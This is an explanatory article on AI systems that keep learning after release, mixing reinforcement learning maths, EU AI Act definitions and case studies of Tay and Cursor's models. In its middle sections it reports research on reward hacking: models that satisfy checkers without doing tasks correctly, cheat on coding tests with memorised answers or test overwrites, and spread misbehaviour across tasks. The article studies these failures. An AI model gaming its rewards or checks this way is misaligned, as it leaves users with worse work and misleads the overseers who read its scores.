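# Self-learning AI systems: how reinforcement learning changes them after release, and who answers for the result

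## What is a self-learning AI system?

A self-learning AI system continues to update its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, after release, based on data from its use. Developers train and test most AI products before release, then leave them unchanged until the next version. What users do this week can change how a self-learning system behaves next week, so the system running in autumn may differ from the one tested in spring. Engineers also call this kind of learning continual, continuous or lifelong learning.

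Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a score after each action makes that action more or less likely in future. This appeals to companies because users produce scores for free whenever they click, skip, accept or complain. But the developer wrote the learning method, the organisation running the system chose its settings, and the users supplied the data, so all of them affect the result. If the system's behaviour drifts from what the developer specified or tested, and harms someone, each of them can blame the others.

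### A music app that learns

Take a music app that picks the next track from two genres, jazz and pop. It keeps one number for each, j and p. Those two numbers are its parameters, or weights. (The language models behind chatbots have billions.) A formula turns the numbers into chances:

probability of jazz = e^j / (e^j + e^p)

With both numbers at zero, the app plays jazz half the time. The rule that gives each option a probability of being chosen is the app's policy. A fuller app would use different probabilities in different situations, such as Monday morning and Saturday night.

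The developer wants the app to play music people enjoy. Enjoyment is hard to measure but skips are easy to count, so the developer settles on a reward: +1 when the listener finishes a track, −1 when they skip it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both parameters after every track. The parameter for the genre just played changes by the step size, times the reward, times one minus the probability of that genre being chosen. The other parameter changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.4, one completed jazz track takes j to 0.2 and p to −0.2, which raises the chance of jazz from 50 to 60 percent. A second completed jazz track raises it to about 67 percent. If the listener had skipped the first track instead, the chance would have fallen to 40 percent.

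Suppose the engineers save j and p every midnight. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, which they can reload if the next day goes badly.

Large systems follow the same scheme, with θ standing for all the parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. *Position* (2026), a conference paper in favour of learning after release, gives the simplest version of the goal as J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], the average reward R over the situations s that occur and the actions a that the policy selects in them. Training adjusts θ to raise this average. According to the paper, learning ends when the learning rule settles permanently on one θ, for instance because the step size has shrunk to zero. So the network itself does not make a system self-learning. With its step size set to zero, the music app would be an ordinary fixed product, even though it would still have the same formula and the same two numbers.

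### Four arrangements that people confuse

A **locked system** keeps its parameters fixed between releases. According to *Position*, most providers of large language models work this way, training on static datasets and releasing new models every few months. A locked system can still give different answers to the same question, because its policy outputs probabilities.

Another kind is **adaptation through context or memory**, which changes a system's behaviour without changing its parameters. A chatbot "learns" that a user is vegetarian, for example, because the software around it stores a note and adds it to the model's input in the next conversation. Deleting the note restores the old behaviour. Users often take this for learning in the full sense, but anyone looking for the cause of a bad answer can, in principle, read the text the model was given, which nobody can do with a change spread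 over billions of parameters.

In **developer retraining**, the developer collects usage data, computes new parameters on its own machines, tests the new checkpoint and releases it. The interval between releases can range from hours to a year. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, ships an improved version of its coding model as often as every five hours. The developer can retrain from scratch each time or update the existing model with the new data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course text on a European Union site, describes updating the existing model as faster but prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks overwrites what the network learned for old ones.

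**Unattended updating** removes the checkpoint review. New parameters go live with no one approving them. The newsletter Interconnects, in *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, quotes a description by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, of a recommendation system called Monolith. After release, "the training does not stop but enters the online training stage": one set of servers learns from live user actions and periodically copies its parameters to the servers that answer users, where they take effect at once. The passage mentions no point at which a person looks at the new numbers. (Monolith learns to predict clicks and purchases, so it is self-learning without being reinforcement learning in the strict sense.)

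Unattended updating can also happen inside a device. MathWorks' *Incremental Learning* (2024), a software vendor's guide, gives the example of a virtual sensor that estimates a battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature, and takes in streaming data as it works. Failures are harder to investigate here than in Monolith, because two cars that left the factory with identical sensors could have different parameters a year later, whereas ByteDance's servers share one current set.

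Lessons stored in memory can also become part of a model's parameters, so the two are not strictly separate. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) extract written lessons from a model's interactions on the user's side, train the model until the lessons are part of its parameters, and repeat the process. In tests on text-based games, accuracy rose over successive rounds.

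### The legal and technical definitions

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has no separate category for self-learning systems. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3, says such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the definition also covers locked systems. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, says that adaptiveness "refers to self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use".

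The term "self-learning" can be read broadly or narrowly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes adaptiveness to include in-context learning and the accumulation of memory, so a chatbot with frozen weights and stored memory would count as adaptive. A narrower reading of "self-learning" could limit it to changes in the model's parameters. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) cannot settle the question because, by their own terms, they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively.

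Engineers use a narrower term, continuous learning, which the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines as "incremental training of an AI system" that continues for as long as the system is in operation. The Estonian glossary AKIT reproduces the entry. Training changes a system's parameters, so a memory feature does not count. Cursor's five-hourly updates and Monolith both meet the definition. Releasing a new model every few months, trained from scratch on a fixed dataset, does not fit it well.

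*Article 3* of the AI Act comes closer to engineers' usage when it defines training data as data used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters". Under this definition, a user's clicks become training data once they are used to update the system, even if the user was only trying to find a song. It is a separate question whether the update is also a "substantial modification", a change large enough for the law to treat the system as new.

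### Three layers of specification

Saying that a system has drifted requires a description of how it was supposed to behave. Developers describe this in three places, and the descriptions can conflict.

The broadest layer is the intended purpose, which in the AI Act means the use that the developer intends and states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For the music app, this might be "helps listeners find music they enjoy". The next layer is written rules of behaviour, such as "never play explicit lyrics on a child's account". The last layer is the reward, here +1 for a finished track and −1 for a skipped one.

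Only the reward affects the parameters during reinforcement learning. The purpose and the rules are written for people to read, and they have no effect on training unless the developer finds a way to turn them into numbers. For example, a listener who falls asleep with headphones on produces a long run of +1s. The app earns a high reward but has learned nothing about what that person likes, and it will now play more of whatever was on while they slept.

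Researchers and lawyers treat a system's goals differently. *Position* adopts the reward hypothesis, an idea associated with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, which holds that the reward function expresses an agent's goals and purposes. The AI Act distinguishes between the two. Under *Recital 12*, the objectives a system pursues can differ from its intended purpose in a given setting. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), describes AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", while the Act's definition also allows for implicit ones. The Act's wording suits learning systems better because a reward can contain an objective that nobody defined, such as "keep sleeping people's tracks running" at the music company.

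The reward can also change. *Position* lists changing goals as a normal part of running a system, because regulations, safety limits and business priorities shift after release. A developer who edits the reward changes part of the specification, so behaviour that met the old specification may not meet the new one.

### Developer, operator and user

The developer builds and trains the system. The AI Act calls this party the provider, and European product liability law usually calls it the manufacturer. The operator is the organisation that puts the system to use, which the Act calls the deployer. A user is a person who interacts with the system, such as someone typing at a keyboard or riding in a car, and the system may learn from their reactions. Someone who uses an AI system for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act and has none of a deployer's duties, even if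 their clicks have shaped the system.

The ISO/IEC standard lists "AI provider" and "AI producer" as separate roles, so the "provider" in a contract that follows the standard is not necessarily the "provider" under the AI Act.

One company can hold two roles, as Lyft does when it builds the software that assigns its own drivers to passengers. A role can also be split between companies. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained its coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model that Cursor did not build. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an AI agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the finished system separately, and their two providers have different obligations. A software firm that buys such an agent would be the deployer and its programmers the users, which brings the number of parties to four.

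### What is in commercial use in late 2026

Learning after release best suits settings where success can be measured, which *Position* calls measurable deployment. The paper argues that a fixed policy becomes outdated in these settings because the system's own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions shift, and situations arise that the training data didn't cover. Developers usually respond by retraining the system when its performance falls to a limit set by human experts, but performance then starts falling again, producing a sawtooth pattern. The paper advocates learning after release, and both of its commercial case studies are successes, but it explains reasonably well why companies use the approach.

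Recommendation has the longest record of unattended updating, with Monolith as the documented example. In ride dispatch, according to *Position*, Lyft's 2021 system was the first documented ride-matching algorithm to keep updating its policy by reinforcement learning from live results. Before the global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, alternating the new policy with another in live service to compare their effects. Because Lyft's system decides who gets which ride, it offers little evidence about automated pricing, where public accounts of how the software learns are much less detailed.

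At least one company, Cursor, now retrains its coding assistant rapidly, but most robot makers do not do the same with their robots. They typically train a policy in simulation and then leave it unchanged, although friction, wear and poor light make the real robot behave differently from the simulated one. Factories are getting some options for retraining. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, a maker of machine-vision software, has added a continual-learning feature for changing production conditions. If a factory does that retraining itself, it takes over part of the developer's job as well as being the operator.

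As of early December 2026, no developer of a leading language model had announced a public model whose weights change continuously in use. xAI's Grok comes closest. *Grok 4.20 Posts 12.11% Returns in Alpha Arena Trading Competition* (Aigazine) describes a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting user feedback, learning and validating, with comparison tests before each release. That is developer retraining on a short schedule, and the evidence for it is weak. *Grok Is Getting Faster and Smarter Every Week, Musk Says* (BASENOR, 2026) relays a one-line post from Elon Musk, xAI's founder, that is equally consistent with new weights, better prompts or faster servers.

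Most products that seem self-learning are either locked models with a memory or models that their developer retrains. Even at ByteDance and Lyft, where updates are automatic, the company that built the system also runs the learning. Public examples of products that keep learning in a customer's hands without the developer's involvement are hard to find.

Research is further along. Language models are "normally trained and then frozen", Downes wrote on 27 November 2026 in a commentary that shares its title with the paper it discusses. The paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan et al., 2026), describes a model that receives its own weights and graded answers, works out what is going wrong and edits the weights directly. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that a model with 27 billion parameters found an internal pattern separating its finished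 answers from those that ran out of space, weakened it, and became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. The edits came from an experimental session with graded problems and used no customer data. Continuous learning from experience is still a goal that new laboratories are being founded to pursue. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (October 2026), Sutton and Javed say their new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts.

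## How does reinforcement learning move a system away from its specification?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's parameters using only the reward, so behaviour moves away from the specification wherever the reward differs from it. This happens even when all the software works as its engineers intended. A short formula shows how fast the behaviour moves and where it stops.

### The policy-gradient update

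Many reinforcement learning methods for language models build on a rule called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it in essentially this form:

∇J(θ) = E[(R(s, a) − b(s)) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

As before, J(θ) is the average reward and E is the average over situations and actions. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. So ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the change that makes action a more likely in situation s, and the bracket in front of it sets the size and sign of that change. R(s, a) is the reward the action earned, and the baseline b(s) is often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. An action becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it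 is below. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Training multiplies the result by a step size and adds it to θ.

The music app's rule is this formula with a baseline of zero. The average covers only actions that the current policy picks, so the training data change whenever the policy changes.

### A coding assistant that stops editing

Suppose a coding assistant can answer a request either by editing the code or by asking a question. Its specification says that when a request is clear it should edit, even if the task is risky. Users accept 40 percent of its risky edits, which earns +1, and reject 60 percent, which earns −1. A risky edit therefore earns −0.2 on average. A question earns 0, because it leaves no code to reject. (The numbers are invented, but Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's model really did learn to put off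 risky edits by asking questions.)

Let p be the probability of asking on a clear but risky task. The assistant's one parameter is z, the log-odds of asking, or log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5. The average reward is

J = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−0.2) = −0.2(1 − p)

A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so the slope of J with respect to z is p(1 − p) × 0.2, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Starting from p = 0.5, the probability of asking therefore rises, on average, at every step. With a step size of 1, it reaches 90 percent after about 66 steps and 99 percent after about 540. The growth slows because an assistant that rarely edits is rarely penalized.

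The system is never rewarded for asking questions. It asks more often only because training makes it less likely to edit. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.1 towards 0, so an engineer who watches only the reward will think the product is getting better.

The developer could apply a penalty of 0.3 for each question, which would instead push the assistant towards never asking on these tasks. Unless asking and not asking have exactly the same average reward, training pushes the assistant towards either always asking or never asking. If the specification requires a question on one risky task in five, the developer would need to do more than change the size of the penalty.

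### The penalty for leaving the original policy

Developers often restrain this movement by charging for distance from the original policy, which they call the reference policy, π_ref. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in short form is:

average reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each answer the new policy could give, we divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm. KL is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed. For an assistant that originally asked 50 percent of the time, KL is 0.005 if it now asks 55 percent of the time, 0.33 at 88 percent and 0.69 at 100 percent. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of KL.

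The policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a prior belief, the original policy, on evidence, the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that for two options the new odds are the old odds times exp(difference in reward / β). The assistant's old odds of asking were 1 to 1, and the difference in reward is 0.2. With β = 1, the new odds are 1.22 to 1, or 55 percent. With β = 0.1, they are 7.4 to 1, or 88 percent.

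So the penalty eventually stops the movement. In principle it also rules out wholly new behaviour. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with zero probability under the original policy stays at zero. This provides little protection in language models, because their output formula gives every possible answer some probability, however small.

The penalty for departing from the original model is the same whether the departure is useful or harmful. If the reward ranks the worse of two answers higher, the optimal policy still shifts towards the worse answer, though less strongly. A large penalty also preserves the original model's faults. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that tying a policy closely to a poor reference model limits how good it can become, while loosening the tie lets it exploit errors in the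 reward.

The average divergence can also be small even when behavior on one kind of task changes a lot. If clear but risky tasks make up one request in a hundred, and the system goes from asking on 50 percent of them to asking on 88 percent while nothing else changes, the divergence averaged over all requests rises by only 0.003.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case in which the penalty fails altogether. This can happen when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve. A policy can then shift a tiny amount of probability onto extremely overrated answers. This adds very little divergence and can raise the average reward without limit, without improving real quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so the result is mainly a warning about rewards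 from other sources.

How far a system that keeps learning can drift depends on which policy serves as the reference for the divergence penalty. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that in practice a developer can measure divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original. The penalty then limits the change in each round but not the total. If every round trains to its optimum, each one multiplies the odds of asking by exp(0.2 / β), so k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. With β = 1, the probability of asking is 55 percent after one round, 88 percent after ten and 98 percent after twenty.

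Developers have reasons to accept this drift. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference during training produced policies on which the reward was more accurate. They also report that some recent language-model projects have stopped using the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve the result.

### Over-optimising a proxy reward

The coding assistant's reward conflicts with its specification from the first step, but more often a system's reward and specification agree at first. A proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, can guide training well until the policy starts producing answers that the proxy scores wrongly. The reward then keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

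Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure this carefully. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a large reward model, a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer, stand in for the humans. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models as proxies and then optimised GPT-3 models against those proxies. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, it followed

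gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the gold score is back at zero, the level of the untrained policy, so the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller b and therefore a later peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy could not explain the decline, at least if the noise is well behaved, because optimising a noisy score wastes some effort on luck but still produces gains, only smaller than expected. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training earlier on the same curve, though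 Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They also used a model in place of human labellers, so the study leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

The same pattern has appeared in newer settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the rise and fall when a language model marks answers against a checklist. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker judge to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one marked the model's answers to a separate set of test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's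 climbed to 72 percent. The stronger judge may be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

A better judge would not have removed the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong judge scored the model's answers against the checklist. The model gained marks by covering more of the listed points, but it got worse at things the list left out, such as accuracy and brevity. Even in the most favourable run with the strong judge, on science questions, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its untrained version when the judge compared answers without the checklist.

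More data about people's preferences helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log(M) and K, where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, multiplies the square root of log(M) by only about 1.4. A developer who lets K grow faster than log(M) is likely to over-optimise. The paper assumes that the comparisons do not depend on what the policy is doing. In a learning loop they do, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

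By contrast, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. The update formula suggests how both findings could be right. Errors that affect all answers equally mostly cancel in the average, so they slow learning without reversing it, while errors that favour one kind of answer steadily push the model towards that kind.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study when systematic errors come to dominate training with automatic checkers that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. Each update reinforces wrong answers in proportion to their share of accepted answers. As that share grows, training pushes harder toward wrong answers, unless learning what is correct counteracts this. In a small simulation, correctness improved when wrong answers made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start of training.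 At 30 percent it improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

They then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. They built the task to be exploitable, so the figures are little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, but they show that a model can learn to satisfy its checker almost every time while rarely doing the task correctly.

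### When the system changes its own users and data

Users of a released product adapt to the system, which then learns from their adapted behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this cycle. A developer fits a model to data, but releasing the model shifts the data, so the model no longer fits. The developer then retrains it, which shifts the data again. Researchers call this performative prediction because the prediction helps change what it predicts.

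*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two possible outcomes of this process. A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data its own release produces, so that retraining returns the same parameters. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once released, would do better on the resulting data, and a stable model need not meet this condition.

Suppose the coding assistant's users write shorter prompts the more they expect questions, and shorter prompts make edits fail more often. A risky edit then earns 0.1 − 0.6p on average, where p is the probability that the assistant asks. At p = 0.5 this gives the same −0.2 as before. β is still 0.1 and the original policy is still the reference. One round of training raises asking to 88 percent. Users adapt, risky edits now earn about −0.43, and the next round raises asking to 99 percent, where it stays. An assistant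 that almost always edited would have led users to write fuller prompts and would have earned about +0.1 per task instead of roughly zero. Retraining never reaches that policy, because each round treats users' current habits as fixed.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that even under very simple shifts in the data, retraining may settle on a model much worse than the best available. A product whose behaviour has stopped changing may therefore still perform badly. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard guarantees that retraining will settle require the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model, relative to how sharply errors grow as the parameters move away from their best values. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, reports similar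 guarantees for reinforcement learning.

In those models the shift in users is a side effect, but it can also become a way to score better. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes.

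Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning methods exploit such shifts. In one experiment, a learner that was supposed to maximise only its immediate reward could give up some of it to earn more on the next turn. A basic learning method almost never did so. The researchers then added an outer layer that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large groups of copies, the learners often gave up immediate reward for later reward, although the reward function had not changed. In a simulated news service, adding the same outer layer made accuracy rise faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.

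These shifts in users were built into the simulation, so its results cannot show how large the shifts are in real products. The results do show that a reward leaves part of a system's behaviour unspecified, and that the choice of learning method determines some of that part. When a company runs several versions of a product and keeps whichever scores best, it does by hand something close to what the outer layer did.

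The policy can also influence the reward used to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often retrain the reward model on fresh judgements of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues expected this to help, because under their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b × d × log(k) to the final gold score. Gauthier and colleagues describe how retraining can backfire. The policy's answers make up the reward model's next training set, and ordinary methods don't account for the policy's influence on that data. If the policy concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, retraining on them can reinforce the error, which the policy then exploits further.

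The disagreement is about whether each new reward model is as good as the last. Gao and colleagues assume a and b stay constant from round to round. In the small networks that Gauthier and colleagues tested, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

If the music app kept separate numbers for Monday morning and Saturday night, a lesson from one would leave the other alone. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation. After one small update for action a in situation s, with step size η, the effect on a different action a′ in a different situation s′ is approximately

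change in log π(a′ | s′) ≈ η × (R(s, a) − b(s)) × [∇ log π(a′ | s′) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

The dot product of the two gradients is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Rewarding the first action then also makes the second, unrewarded action more likely. If a coding assistant is rewarded for asking about risky edits, and asking about routine ones depends on much the same parameters, it will start asking about routine edits too.

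Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, modelled this kind of spread in language models that learn programming by reinforcement learning. They estimated how much more a model cheated on other problems after being rewarded for cheating on one. On the three most influential problems, the models took shortcuts, such as writing code that returned memorised answers for a few known inputs. These were not the most common failures at the start, so counting failures would not have identified them.

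*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how training on one narrow task can produce harmful behaviour across unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and says the reason is still contested. The behaviour also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which test questions would later draw bad answers. This suggests that the original model, as well as the new data, helps determine where the effects of training appear.

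### What a developer can foresee

Developers can often easily predict which way training will push a system's behavior. For the coding assistant, they only need to compare the average reward for attempting a request (−0.2) with the average for not attempting it (0), and they could estimate both from a few hundred logged requests before turning the learning on. If a failed attempt loses as much reward as a successful one gains, and not attempting scores zero, training will discourage attempts that fail more often than they succeed.

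Predicting when a model will start exploiting a loophole is harder, but sometimes possible. Deng and colleagues gave language models programming problems with a known loophole, such as the chance to overwrite the tests, and recorded 325 training runs. They then built a simulator to predict when at least half of a model's attempts would exploit the loophole. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted when this would typically happen in a larger model, under different training settings, with an error of 11.3 percent. Estimates from five real training runs under each setting were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 percent.

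A model's rate of cheating before training did not determine when cheating would take over, and runs with identical settings reached that point at different times. Cheating tended to take over earlier when the model made more attempts per problem or when training started with easy problems. The simulator needed earlier runs on the same problems and a detector for the cheat, so it can forecast the spread of a known exploit but cannot identify one that nobody has thought of. It also does not model users who adapt.

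Studying the training record more closely will not reliably reveal an unknown exploit. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and parameters would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, because training responds only to the verdicts. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the training loop, such as a person checking whether the code does its job.

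A developer who correctly calculates the direction of change learns only which class of behaviour will grow. In the coding example, the developer could know before release that risky edits would decline, but not what users would get instead. Any response that leaves no code to reject earns 0, whether it is a sensible question, a pointless one, a request for confirmation or a long plan with no edit. Since these all earn the same reward, which one becomes most common depends on how often the original policy produced each, what carries over from other tasks through the network's shared parameters, and chance.

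## What happened when commercial systems learned from their users?

Few companies have described in detail what their products learned from users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case but one of the worst documented. Cursor and OpenAI have described more recent systems in enough detail to show how the policy-gradient update works in real products.

### Microsoft's Tay (2016)

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the online style of Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and two messaging services. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes Tay's official site, where Microsoft said it had made the chatbot from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised there that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

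It is still unclear how this was supposed to work. Fortune (2016) noted that Microsoft gave no details of the AI techniques at launch. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) later announced a catalogue of attacks on such systems, compiled with the research organisation MITRE and others. The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* lists the incident as "Tay Poisoning" and states that Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data. So Tay was probably a self-learning system, at least by design. But Microsoft has not published the learning rule or the timing of any updates, or said whether Tay's training used a reward, so outsiders cannot tell how far its parameters changed in the roughly 16 hours it was online.

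BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* traced many of Tay's worst tweets to a "repeat after me" game, which required no learning. One user turned to the game after Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark. Other offensive posts, including a reply denying the Holocaust, did not come from the game. Those may reflect what Tay learned from users or the public data that Microsoft had collected before launch.

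Anyone on Twitter could see the failure. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan joined in as word spread that Tay would post almost anything. Microsoft deleted tweets and took the bot offline within a day. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test, then withdrew it again.

Microsoft's explanation changed over those first days. In its initial statement, in Fortune (2016), the company attributed the problem to Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in an email quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, later apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He still described an attack but admitted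 a "critical oversight" and wrote: "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." BBC's *Tay* noted that Lee did not say what vulnerability the attack had exploited.

New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* quotes Caroline Sinders, who argued more bluntly that a bot people can teach to be racist has a design flaw. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft's similar bots in China and Japan had not had the same trouble, which suggests that the outcome depended partly on the users. But Microsoft had let strangers choose what Tay posted in public, and pranks against a heavily publicised chatbot were easy to foresee.

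### Cursor's Tab model (2025)

Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and, if it is confident enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

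0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. (The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.)

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. Speed matters because the policy-gradient formula requires data from the current policy.

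The new model became the default in September 2025 (C# Corner, *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers used to see 100 suggestions, accept 30 and reject 70, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49.

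So programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions. The same mechanism stopped the imaginary coding assistant from editing, but Cursor wanted more restraint and chose the break-even point to get it.

Cursor could have put that restraint in a separate filter, which would have been easier to inspect. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe one that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used in 2022. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15 percent. An engineer can read that threshold in the code, but Tab's is in its weights, and the reward shows only what that threshold should be.

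Acceptance is also still a proxy for quality. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pointed out that people sometimes accept a flawed suggestion because fixing it would be more work. Training on those acceptances favours code that is almost right. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a newer Copilot model delivered 20 percent more characters that users accepted and kept, a measure that partly addresses this problem. Cursor gave no such figure for Tab.

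Cursor reported no fault in Tab and did not discuss responsibility in its post. Lyft was improving its live dispatch system with online reinforcement learning four years before Cursor did this with Tab, although RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful case of improving a live service this way.

### Cursor's Composer (March 2026)

Composer is a larger model that edits files and runs commands for the user. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor updates it. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

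Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. These are modest gains, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Edit survival is at least a better measure than acceptance, because the user has had time to find the edit's faults.

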